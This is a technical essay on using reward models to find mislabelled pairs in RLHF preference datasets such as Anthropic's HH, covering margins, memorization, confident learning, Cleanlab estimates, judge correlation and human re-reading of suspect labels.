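Noisy labels can still show which of two reward models is better, but they shrink the measured difference. A true accuracy gap of ten points is measured as 6.7 points, so a test needs more pairs to detect it. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculated how many noisy test examples are worth one perfectly labelled example, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. For a reward model that is right 85% of the time, a standard variance calculation shows that about 3.4 noisy pairs are worth one perfectly labelled pair, provided the error rate is known.

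### What the size of the margin adds

Margins of −0.1 and −5 both contradict the label, but −5 is much stronger evidence that the label is wrong. If the Bradley-Terry formula correctly converts a margin into the probability that the higher-scored answer is better, that probability can replace *q*. At a margin of −1, *q* is 73% and the label has a 35% chance of being wrong. At −3, that chance rises to 80%. The label is equally likely to be right or wrong at a margin of about −1.6.

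Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found the expected pattern in Anthropic's dataset. They sorted validation pairs by the average margin from ten reward models and had GPT-4 label them too. GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the human labels in the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54% where the margin was near zero and 16% in the 500 pairs with the lowest. GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, but an 80-point difference is hard to explain by bias alone. *CAMEL* (2026) similarly reports that a model that compares both answers at once makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low.

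Easy pairs probably have fewer label errors too, which makes the calculation less favourable to the reward model. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found that annotators agreed more on pairs where two language models gave consistent verdicts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make more mistakes when two answers have similar scores.

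In the earlier example, annotators mislabel 5% of the easy half of the pairs and 35% of the hard half. If the reward model is right on 97% of the easy pairs and 65% of the hard pairs, it contradicts 8% of the easy labels, and 63% of those contradictions are label errors. It contradicts 46% of the hard labels, but only half of those contradictions are label errors, so a contradiction on a hard pair doesn't indicate whether the label or the model is right. About 86% of all contradictions are on hard pairs.

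The reward model also learns to predict labels, not which response is actually better. If every label had the same 16.4% chance of being wrong, an ideal reward model would never give a label a probability above 83.6%, and every margin would fall between −1.63 and 1.63. Larger margins mean either that some pairs have cleaner labels or that the reward model is overconfident. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random and found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% rather than reversing. A cut-off of −3 therefore catches fewer errors when the training labels are noisier, even though there are more errors to catch.

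Developers can check whether a reward model is overconfident by comparing its predicted probabilities with the choices annotators made, as Anthropic did. This shows whether contradictions are as common at each margin as the formula predicts, but not whether the reward model or the label is wrong in a given case.

A single cut-off may also mean different things for different prompts. Kutalev and Markoff point out that training compares only answers to the same prompt, so a mediocre answer to one prompt can score 100 while a very good answer to another scores 1. They argue that margins may not be comparable either, so a gap of 1,000 on one prompt may mean no more than a gap of 1 on another.

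The Bradley-Terry formula gives a margin of 3 the same odds whatever the prompt, but a reward model can be overconfident about jokes and underconfident about code, even if its probabilities are right on average. Someone looking for suspect labels would do better to check the probabilities separately for each type of task, or to compare margins only within a type.

### When mistakes are not independent

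Lam and Stork also derived limits on a classifier's true error rate when its mistakes and the labeller's are related. Such limits can be wide. If 16.4% of labels are wrong and the reward model contradicts 26.5% of all labels, simple counting puts the share of contradictions that are label errors anywhere from zero to 62%. The 53% in the table depends on assuming that the two kinds of mistakes are independent.

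Memorization breaks that assumption. If the reward model trained on a wrong label, it may have learned to give the wrong answer the higher score, in which case the contradiction disappears. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, says that reward models tend to memorize heavily and that their performance collapsed when they were trained on the same data a second time. Suppose a reward model that would otherwise be right 85% of the time memorizes a random half of the labels. The contradiction rate halves to 13%, which makes the dataset look cleaner even though the labels haven't changed. Label errors still make up 53% of the contradictions, but the contradictions now include only about 43% of all the label errors instead of 85%.

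A bias that annotators and the reward model share has a similar effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that people tend to favour longer answers and answers that match their own beliefs, and that reward models learn both biases.

Suppose the reward model is still right on 85% of all pairs, but on only half of the mislabelled ones. The contradiction rate drops to 15%, and half of the label errors go undetected because the model's choice matches the wrong label. Measured accuracy rises to 85%, although a perfect reward model would score only 83.6%. A reward model that scores above 83.6% may therefore have learned the annotators' mistakes, unless the error rate was lower than assumed.

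A reward model can also exaggerate a slight human bias, which produces false alarms. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's and found that the models chose vague or jargon-heavy answers too often. Their choices on structured formatting were much closer to people's. When an annotator correctly rejects a vague answer, the reward model may disagree and make the label look wrong.

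Some pairs have no single right answer. If 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other, a reward model that perfectly predicts the majority will contradict 16% of the labels, even though none of them is a mistake. Developers who screen annotators instead of labels can also treat minority opinions as errors. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three methods for detecting careless annotators and found that the methods can remove people with minority opinions instead. It also found that most careless annotators' labels look much like those of good annotators.

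*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that one-off, anonymous choices can't show whether people were guessing, held firm but opposite views, or picked an answer only because the form required one. A better reward model trained on those choices can't show this either.

Two changes to the labelling can. An option to abstain shows how many people have no preference, and asking the same people again shows how much of the disagreement lasts:

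lasting disagreement = 2 × (how often different people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves)

In the 84–16 example, two different people disagree 27% of the time. If each person has a firm view, nobody changes their answer when asked again, and the lasting disagreement is 0.54. If each choice is instead a weighted coin toss, people also disagree with themselves 27% of the time, and the lasting disagreement is zero. The formula assumes that people don't repeat their first answer from memory. As with any test based on repeats, a minority taste and a consistent mistake give the same result.

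### Scoring each pair with a model that never saw it

The direct way to avoid memorization is to score each pair with a reward model that wasn't trained on it. A team can split the dataset into four parts, train a reward model on three, score the fourth, and repeat until every pair has a score. This takes four training runs, and each model learns from only three-quarters of the data. Pairs from the same conversation should stay in the same part, or the model will have trained on something very close to the pair it is scoring.

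Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much training on a pair changes the probability that a reward model gives to the human choice. They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of two datasets, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out of the other five. For each pair, they compared the average probability across the 20 runs with the average across the five. They kept all the pairs from one person together when splitting the data.

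Most pairs scored well whether or not the reward model had trained on them. In PRISM, the chosen answer in the pairs that depended most on memorization was often very short, sometimes a single word. The reward models had learned that people usually prefer longer answers that do what the user asked, and they had to memorize the exceptions. They also had to memorize cases where people preferred a refusal or an answer from a language model that usually lost.

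Held-out scoring therefore reveals errors that memorization would hide, but it also removes what the model had learned about unusual pairs with correct labels. If a user asks for a one-word answer and the annotator chooses it over three paragraphs, a held-out model may well flag the label as an error. Verhoeven and colleagues caution that their estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each pair has only five held-out scores, but the pattern is a good reason to check the length of suspect answers before blaming the annotator.

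### Confident learning

A contradiction treats any probability above 50% as a verdict. Confident learning sets a higher bar based on how sure the model usually is. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed it for ordinary classification, such as naming the animal in a photo. To apply it to preference pairs, a team can put the answers in random order and use two classes, "first is better" and "second is better". The method then works as follows:

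1. Score every pair with a model that did not train on it, as above, to get a probability for each class.
2. For each class, take all the pairs with that label and average the probability the model gives to the label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Flag a pair labelled "first is better" if its probability for "second is better" reaches the threshold for that class, and do the same in the other direction.
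4. Count the flagged and unflagged pairs for each label, leaving out those that reach neither threshold, and scale the counts up to estimate how many labels in the whole dataset are wrong.
5. Remove the flagged pairs, or the estimated number of errors starting with the most suspicious, and train a new model on the rest.

If both thresholds are 70%, the method flags a pair labelled "first is better" only when the second answer has at least a 70% probability of being better, which corresponds to a margin of about −0.85. At 60%, the model's prediction contradicts the label, but the method doesn't flag the pair. The thresholds also adjust for a model that is overconfident about one class. This helps with classes such as "leopard" and "jaguar", but much less when the classes differ only in the order of the answers.

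Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others, even if the model's probabilities are somewhat off. One condition is that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. For randomly ordered pairs, this means that a pair of answers about the capital of France is as likely to be mislabelled as a pair of poems. Pan, Yang and colleagues argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) that preference labels don't meet this condition, because complex and ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement.

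Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, which implements confident learning, to estimate noise in five datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the samples. These estimates are hard to interpret because they applied it to single answers instead of pairs, and a bad answer can be correctly marked "chosen" if the other one was worse. Single answers are also harder to judge. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier was 5 to 15 points less accurate at telling whether a single answer had been chosen or rejected than at picking the better of two.

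Even when a model is very confident that a label is wrong, a person needs to check it. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is right and gives an example where it is about 3.7%. The prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and no other text. The chosen answer began with the correct number, 13, but clearly broke the instructions by then answering a series of questions nobody had asked. The label could still be defended if the rejected answer was just a wrong number.

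### Adding more reward models, or different ones

Averaging several reward models reduces the effect of chance in training. Wang and colleagues trained their ten models on the same pairs in different random orders. On one pair, about how to study for a test, the average margin was −5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so the models' contradiction of the label was clearly not a fluke of one training run. But all ten learned from the same annotators, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error every judge shares moves the average without causing disagreement among the judges.

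Using different models helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that compare two answers, which are not quite the same as reward models but serve the same purpose. They estimated how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors)

Ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*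 (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

Mixing strong and weak judges raised the effective number of independent opinions to 3.8 but lowered accuracy, because the weak judges were wrong more often. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

A reward model trained on a different dataset can't have memorized the labels under review or learned those annotators' habits. But it may have learned different criteria, and it may be inaccurate on unfamiliar answers. Kutalev and Markoff's reward model, trained on other models' answers, agreed with annotators on only 56% of the target model's pairs. If 16.4% of those labels were wrong and the reward model's mistakes were independent of the annotators', the reward model was right on about 59% of pairs. It contradicted 44% of the labels, and only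 22% of those contradicted labels would have been wrong.

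## What reward models find in public and company datasets

Researchers have used reward models to check Anthropic's public HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset more often than any other. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on it, each built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For about 25% of the training pairs, the models' average score was higher for the response the labeler rejected than for the one the labeler chose.

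The ten models had trained on those same pairs, so they had probably memorized some labels they would otherwise have contradicted. This effect was probably smaller than usual because each model went through the data only once. When the researchers trained a reward model for longer, its agreement with the training labels kept rising while its agreement with held-out labels stalled or fell slightly. A team that trained for longer would therefore count fewer contradictions in the same dataset.

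In the pair about studying for a test, the annotator apparently chose the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice about splitting up the material, reviewing it regularly and avoiding distractions. The pair's average margin was −5.86, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to about a 0.3% chance of that choice. Reward models often misjudge very short answers that people had good reason to prefer, but it's hard to think of a good reason here.

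In another pair, which had an average margin of 0.0027, the user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running they are interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. Neither choice could reasonably count as a mistake.

### GPT-4 as a check on the ten models

The GPT-4 check described earlier used the 10% of the data that Wang and colleagues had kept out of training. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% of the 500 with margins near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. With 500 pairs, 54.4% is barely distinguishable from chance.

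The 16.4% agreement rate covers only the 500 held-out pairs on which the reward models contradicted the annotators most strongly. About 17,000 of the dataset's roughly 170,000 pairs were held out. If a quarter of the held-out pairs had negative margins, as in the training data, there were about 4,250 contradictions, and the 500 pairs were roughly one in eight of them. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators more often as the margin rose, so its agreement rate across all the contradictions was somewhere between 16% and 54%. It therefore agreed with the reward models on between 46% and 84% of them, perhaps about two-thirds.

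GPT-4 can also be wrong. In a separate test, it agreed with people 91% of the time, and people agreed with each other 93% of the time. But that test compared answers from the team's newly trained models, which may have been easier to tell apart than the answers in HH. No person re-read the lowest 500 pairs, so nobody knows how many of GPT-4's 418 reversals were correct.

### "Alignment resistance"

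*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) defines "alignment resistance" as the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, which is the same as the contradiction rate. The term implies that the reward model is at fault, and the researchers do treat the human labels as correct for this measure.

They studied two public reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The first had trained on three other datasets, and the second had trained on those and HH. At 435 million parameters, both were much smaller than the models in the previous audit. The first contradicted 43% of HH's 160,800 training pairs, and the second contradicted 26%. (The paper's abstract ties the 26% to parts of the dataset where a language model disagreed with people, but the calculation covers every pair.)

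The researchers also used GPT-4 Turbo to work out a preference for each pair. The table compares it with the human labels.

| Which reward models matched the human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48% | 86% |
| Only the one trained on HH | 26% | 74% |
| Neither | 18% | 34% |
| Only the one not trained on HH | 8% | 47% |

In the last two rows, which contain the contradictions, GPT-4 Turbo sided with the reward model about 62% of the time, weighted by row size. That is close to the rough estimate of two-thirds for the ten-model audit. But the agreement rates exclude the 73% of all pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo had no preference. If that share was the same in every row, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model both preferred the rejected answer in only about 4% of the dataset.

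*SEAL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the ties arose. GPT-4 Turbo read each conversation separately and judged, yes or no, whether the last answer was helpful and whether it was harmless, instead of comparing two answers directly. It called 94% of chosen answers and 90% of rejected answers harmless, so the harmlessness verdict rarely separated the two. An excellent answer and an adequate one could both be judged helpful and harmless, which would count as a tie.

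In some pairs, neither answer is much better than the other. In one example, a user asks whether it is legal to shoot at a Chinese flag. One answer begins "Sure" and then tells the user to find another way to express themselves, while the other tells them to stop asking questions about the United States government. Revel and colleagues also looked at pairs themselves and found that the answers were often indistinguishable, though they don't give a count.

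The rule for combining the two verdicts could also create disagreements. It favored a helpful but harmful answer over a harmless but unhelpful one, so in the harmlessness part of the dataset, an annotator who correctly preferred a safe refusal to dangerous help would count as disagreeing with GPT-4 Turbo.

Another experiment suggests that some contradictions are mistakes by the reward model. The researchers had a language model reword 1% of the dataset without changing the meaning. This shouldn't affect which answer is better, but the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Contradictions became more likely when the chosen answer took on a less positive tone or the rejected answer a more positive one.

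Eloquence may have a similar effect. The reward model scored eloquent answers 0.81 points higher on average than other answers with the same features, and it contradicted annotators more often when the answer they rejected was eloquent. An annotator's correct decision to reject a well-written but wrong answer could easily be flagged as a suspected error.

### The same rate need not mean the same pairs

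*RLTHF* (2025), which describes a way to direct human labelling towards difficult pairs, also reports negative margins for 25% of HH. Three groups using different reward models thus found almost the same rate. Yeh and colleagues' three-person panel also reversed 25% of the labels in its small sample, and GPT-4 reversed 27% of the labels on the training pairs in *Elephant in the Room*.

Finding that two methods each flag about a quarter of the labels doesn't show that a quarter are wrong, because the methods may have flagged different pairs. If each flagged a random quarter of a dataset, they would have only about 6% of its pairs in common. The researchers would need to compare the lists pair by pair to show that the methods had found the same mistakes. Only the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo comes close to doing this for the full training set, and it leaves out most of the pairs.

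*RLTHF* also found negative margins for 20% of the pairs in a dataset of Reddit summaries. Revel and colleagues report much higher "resistance" rates of 66% for OpenAI's summary comparisons and 49% for another dataset. The 66% figure would mean that their reward model did worse than guessing on summaries it had trained on. Both figures make more sense as agreement rates, which would make the contradiction rates 34% and 51%, though 51% would still be surprisingly high.

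### An outside reward model

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the public reward model FsfairX to score five datasets that developers often use for DPO. FsfairX scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of the pairs in four of them: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer (here, Nvidia's 2024 preference dataset).

FsfairX was trained on a mixture of preference datasets. If that mixture included any of the audited pairs, the model may have memorized some of their labels. The researchers got broadly similar results with a second reward model, but nobody re-read the contradictions.

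GPT-4, rather than people, rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so a contradiction there is a disagreement between two models. In HelpSteer, most margins were close to zero, which suggests that many of the contradictions involved pairs of similar answers. Djuhera and colleagues make the same point and suggest that some preferences were arbitrary.

The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer contradictions. The researchers think this is because missing features and syntax errors make bad code easier to spot. But in some pairs the two programs do exactly the same thing, and the chosen one only has more comments. A reward model that gives higher scores to code with more comments would match those labels whether or not a programmer agreed with them.

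### What the Cleanlab percentages count

The widest range of figures comes from the Cleanlab estimates by Pan and colleagues.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
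| HH | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Votes on Reddit comments | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

These are almost certainly not error rates for preference pairs. The total of 321,600 is exactly twice HH's 160,800 training pairs, and the 2024 version of *SEAL* gives the same total for the separate chosen and rejected conversations. Pan and colleagues also say that their work concerns reward models that learn from one answer at a time. Their appendix on implementation names Cleanlab but doesn't explain how they prepared HH or SHP. They most likely labelled every chosen answer "good" and every rejected answer "bad", then used Cleanlab to find labels that seemed wrong.

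This method can flag correct labels as errors. Suppose answers vary in quality from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and annotators always pick the better of two. An answer with a quality of 0.8 beats 80% of possible opponents, so a perfect classifier that sees only this answer gives it an 80% chance of having been chosen. If its opponent had a quality of 0.9, the annotator correctly rejected it, but its label looks wrong.

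In this example, confident learning sets both thresholds at two-thirds and flags one label in nine. After scaling up its counts, it estimates that one label in six is wrong, even though the annotators made no mistakes.

The method can do much worse on real pairs. The two conversations in an HH pair are identical until the last answer, and the last answers are often similar. One conversation is labeled "good" and the other "bad", so a classifier that sees them separately has little information to distinguish them. As the answers become more alike, the share of labels that look wrong approaches 50%.

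SHP's figure is 47.77%, close to 50%. Its labels come from votes on Reddit comments, not from people paid to compare pairs of them, and a comment's votes depend partly on how many people saw it and when. The figure could be close to 50% because votes are a poor guide to quality, or because good comments often lost to slightly better ones.

The three datasets with low figures probably used a different kind of label. For their experiments, Pan and colleagues split each dataset's answers at the median of one score: helpfulness for HelpSteer, overall quality for UltraFeedback and severity of harm for PKU-SafeRLHF. If they prepared the data for Cleanlab in the same way, the 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF measures how often a harm rating seemed to be on the wrong side of the median, not how often someone preferred the wrong answer.

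Splitting scores at the median also hides small differences between answers on the same side of it. If two answers have scores of 8 and 7 and the median is 6, both are "good", and Cleanlab has no basis for flagging either. A reward model that scores the second answer higher still contradicts the ranking. This probably explains much of the gap for UltraFeedback, where Cleanlab flagged 6% of answers and FsfairX contradicted the ranking in 20–30% of pairs.

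The difference matters because Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab's estimate to decide how much of a dataset their training method can ignore. On HH, the method would ignore 39% of the answers, many of which may be labeled correctly.

### Accuracy on company data

Companies rarely publish audits of their labels, but their reports sometimes give a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, which shows how often the model contradicts the labels.

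For Meta's helpfulness reward model, the *Llama 2* report gives a figure for each of the annotators' four grades.

| Annotator's grade | Accuracy | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 19.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 45.3% |

Overall, the reward model disagreed with about 37% of the labels. The disagreements at the bottom of the table are weak evidence of label errors, because the annotators themselves had little or no preference. At the top, where annotators saw a large difference between the answers, the reward model ranked 19.3% of pairs the other way round, and in each of those pairs at least one of them had probably made a serious mistake. Rereading those pairs would have been a good first step in looking for label errors, but Meta didn't publish a rereading.

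OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT's reward models had only learned the habits of particular contractors. The team split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models matched the choices of unfamiliar contractors 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for contractors whose labels they had trained on. Learning a contractor's habits therefore added only about three percentage points of accuracy.

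The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted an unfamiliar contractor's choice almost as well as another contractor would. If 16.4% of the labels were wrong and the errors were independent, the formula in the previous section implies that the reward model was right on about 79% of pairs. Label errors would then explain about 43% of its disagreements with unfamiliar contractors, so someone who always sided with the model in those disagreements would be wrong more often than right.

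### Why the figures range so widely

The table compares the main results. The first two rows probably understate how often a reward model would disagree with labels it was not trained on.

| Labels | What checked them | Had it trained on these labels? | Contradicted or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Ten reward models, averaged | Yes | About 25% of pairs |
| HH | OpenAssistant's reward model | Yes | 26% of pairs |
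| HH | Cleanlab | Not stated | 39%, probably of single answers |
| UltraFeedback | FsfairX | Unclear | 20–30% of pairs |
| UltraFeedback | Cleanlab | Not stated | 6%, probably of single answers |
| Meta's helpfulness data | Meta's reward model | No | 37% of pairs |
| InstructGPT data | Reward models trained on other contractors | No | 30% of pairs |

The Cleanlab figures measure something different, and without them the range is much narrower, from about 20% to 37%. Differences between the pairs could explain most of the remaining variation. In Meta's helpfulness data, the rate rises from 19% to 45% as the annotators' preferences weaken, even though the company and the reward model stay the same.

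Meta's reward model disagreed with 37% of Meta's own labels but only 28% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels. Meta's pairs became harder to judge as its model improved, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean its annotators were less careful. A company's disagreement rate can therefore rise because its model is improving, even if its annotators make no more mistakes.

The contradiction rate also depends on the reward model. OpenAssistant's rate on HH fell from 43% to 26% after training on the dataset, with the labels unchanged. Some of that fall came from learning what Anthropic's annotators valued, such as harmlessness. Other things being equal, the earlier reward model scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, while the later one scored them 2.09 points higher. Many of the earlier contradictions evidently came from a difference in criteria.

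### Pairs that people re-read

The best human check of suspect HH labels comes from Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained a reward model on 15,000 helpfulness pairs and selected pairs by their estimated effect on the model's performance on a smaller set of trusted pairs, rather than by their margins.

An influence function makes this estimate without retraining the model. It calculates how the model would change if one training pair counted slightly more, and whether that change would raise or lower the loss on the trusted pairs. A pair that raises the loss moves the model's scores away from the trusted labels. Pairs with a negative margin, where the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one, tend to move the scores further, but a negative margin alone isn't enough to put a pair at the top of the list.

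The choice of trusted pairs determines which kind of error the method targets. To find annotators swayed by length, the researchers used 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was concise. To find those swayed by flattery or agreement, they used 171 pairs in which the better answer was helpful and objective.

For each bias, the researchers took the 100 training pairs with the most harmful estimated effect and another 100 at random. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, then chose the more helpful and honest answer in each pair, or called it a tie. They saw the answers in random order and didn't know which one the original annotator had chosen.

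| Pairs re-read | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length bias, 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length bias, 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flattery bias, 100 most suspect | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Flattery bias, 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The method found more errors than random selection did. For length bias, the suspect pairs were 3.6 times as likely to have the wrong label. Min and colleagues report that the chosen answers in these pairs often contained factual errors, which makes the reversals more convincing than if they reflected only a difference in taste.

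The authors could still have guessed some of the original labels. They knew the method looked for annotators who preferred long answers, so the longer answer in a suspect pair was more likely to be the original choice. The two readers who weren't authors reduce this risk somewhat, but the paper doesn't report their verdicts separately.

The readers reversed the labels on 13% of one random sample and 33% of the other, a gap too large to be chance. Both samples came from Anthropic's helpfulness data, but from separate training sets that may have differed in difficulty. The readers may also have become stricter. Either way, a single re-reading of 100 pairs could give a very misleading error rate for HH.

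The readers often sided with the original annotator, even on the most suspect pairs. Excluding ties, they reversed 55% of the suspect labels for length and 60% for flattery. These pairs were the top 0.7% of the training set, a more extreme selection than the lowest 3% in the ten-model audit, where GPT-4 reversed 84%. The difference is a good reason to have people check some of the audit's 500 pairs, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 was too quick to reverse labels, because the selection methods differ.

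Kutalev and Markoff at SaluteDevices ran the only comparable check of a company's own labels. They trained a reward model on their preference data, scored the same data with it, and examined the pairs with negative margins, where the model scored the rejected response above the preferred one. They report that many of those labels were wrong.

This is useful evidence because the company employed professional annotators and gave them ranked criteria for each type of task. For factual questions, truthfulness came first, followed by completeness, clarity and conciseness. For casual chat, empathy came first, and an answer didn't have to be truthful or complete. Someone re-reading a pair can often use these criteria to tell a mistake from a difference in taste. A reward model could easily apply the factual criteria to a chat pair and, contrary to the label, score the rejected answer higher because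 it was more accurate.

Kutalev and Markoff don't report how many pairs they examined, how they selected them, how many labels they reversed, or whether the readers knew which answer the annotator had chosen. A reader who opens a pair because the reward model flagged it already has reason to expect a mistake.

"Many" could also mean a small share of the contradictions. The company's dataset had about 200,000 pairs. A reward model trained on a length-balanced version of it matched roughly 76% of held-out labels, assuming the test pairs had the same mix of long and short winners as the full dataset. At that rate, a reward model would contradict about 48,000 labels. If 1,000 of those were real errors, they would seem like many to the person reading them but would be only 2% of the contradictions.

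The company could have estimated a rate by mixing 200 randomly chosen contradictions with 200 other pairs, hiding the original labels and asking annotators to judge all 400 again. At the $2.50 per judgement assumed earlier, this would cost $1,000 with one new judgement per pair, or $3,000 with three.

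## What happens when suspect labels are added, removed or flipped

Researchers can measure how much damage wrong labels do by adding wrong labels of their own, even if they don't know which of the original labels are wrong. Shen and colleagues flipped randomly chosen labels in four datasets, including HH, and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They report that accuracy hardly changed until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels.

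With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model kept more than 90% of their best accuracy. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A reward model that drops from 70% accuracy to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. In the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on HH kept only 79% of its best accuracy. If its best were 70%, it would fall to about 55%.

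### Why random flips shrink margins first

Suppose annotators mark the better answer of a pair "chosen" with probability *p*, and someone then flips a random share *f* of the labels. The new probability is:

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = ½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½)

Flipping a fraction *f* of the labels moves *p*, the probability that a label favours the better answer, towards one half, but not past it unless *f* exceeds 50%. If *p* is 0.9 and *f* is 30%, the new probability is 0.66, and an ideal reward model's margin shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66. The model still ranks the better answer first, and accuracy depends only on the ranking. In Shen and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, flipping 30% of the labels even improved calibration. The reward model had been overconfident, and flipping reduced the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual results from 0.183 to 0.086.

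Smaller margins take more pairs to learn. Flipping a fraction f of the labels shrinks the useful signal in each label to 1 − 2f of its original size, so the number of pairs needed for the same precision grows by a factor of roughly 1 ÷ (1 − 2f)². That is about 6 times as many pairs at 30% flipped, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A large dataset can make up for 30% flipped labels but probably not 45%.

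Real datasets also contain errors already. If 25% of HH's labels were wrong to begin with, as the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers suggests, flipping another 30% at random would raise the error rate to 40% rather than 55%, because some flips would correct existing mistakes. These existing errors may explain why accuracy fell proportionally most on HH for three of the four models.

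Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how corrupted labels affect the model trained on them. They used a large reward model in place of human annotators and treated its preferences as correct. They then corrupted some of the labels, trained a 770-million-parameter model on the resulting dataset with DPO, and used the same reward model to compare the trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

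Up to a label error rate of 30%, each additional ten percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, each additional ten lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made the model worse when 50% were wrong.

### Errors with a pattern

Gao and colleagues introduced label errors in three ways. They flipped labels at random, made errors more likely when two answers had similar scores, or added random noise to each answer's score before comparing the two. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm, and the researchers conclude that the rate of errors matters more than the type.

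That conclusion doesn't cover biases that annotators share. In all three simulations, the better answer to each prompt still had at least an even chance of being preferred, so the errors tended to cancel out. Suppose instead that 20% of pairs contain one answer with an impressive but broken link, and annotators wrongly prefer that answer 70% of the time. If they make no other mistakes, 14% of all labels are wrong. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will rank all the link pairs incorrectly, and more labels from the same annotators won't help. Training will then teach the target model to add links. If the same number of errors were spread at random, an ideal reward model would rank every pair correctly.

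*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats the chance of a flipped label as dependent on the prompt and the two answers. It assumes that annotators start with a sound preference and that outside factors then corrupt it. That assumption fits a misclick or a tired annotator better than someone who honestly trusts the link.

The type of error also determines whether filtering helps. When errors clustered on pairs whose two answers had similar scores, Gao and colleagues improved the target model by removing those pairs, even though the best setting discarded more than half the data. Filtering didn't help when labels were flipped at random, since those errors were just as common among the clear pairs. Keeping almost nothing but the clearest pairs hurt the model in every case. The filter had an unrealistic advantage because it used the same reward model that defined the correct labels.

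### Training on suspect pairs alone

To test suspect labels in HH, Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by the average margin of their ten reward models, cut the list into ten equal slices and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two slices with the lowest margins did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and models trained on the next two were right about half the time. The other six slices were all useful, though the one with the highest margins was not the best. Models trained on the two lowest slices did much better after the researchers flipped the labels.

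Correct labels could produce the same result, though the researchers take it as confirmation that the labels were wrong. Suppose the longer answer really is better in 80% of pairs and every label is correct. A reward model that learns to favour length will contradict the labels on the other 20%. A second model trained only on those pairs will learn to favour short answers and will be wrong on 80% of held-out pairs. If the labels are flipped before training, it will be right on 80%. The lowest slices clearly conflict with the rest of HH, but the researchers had selected them for that conflict.

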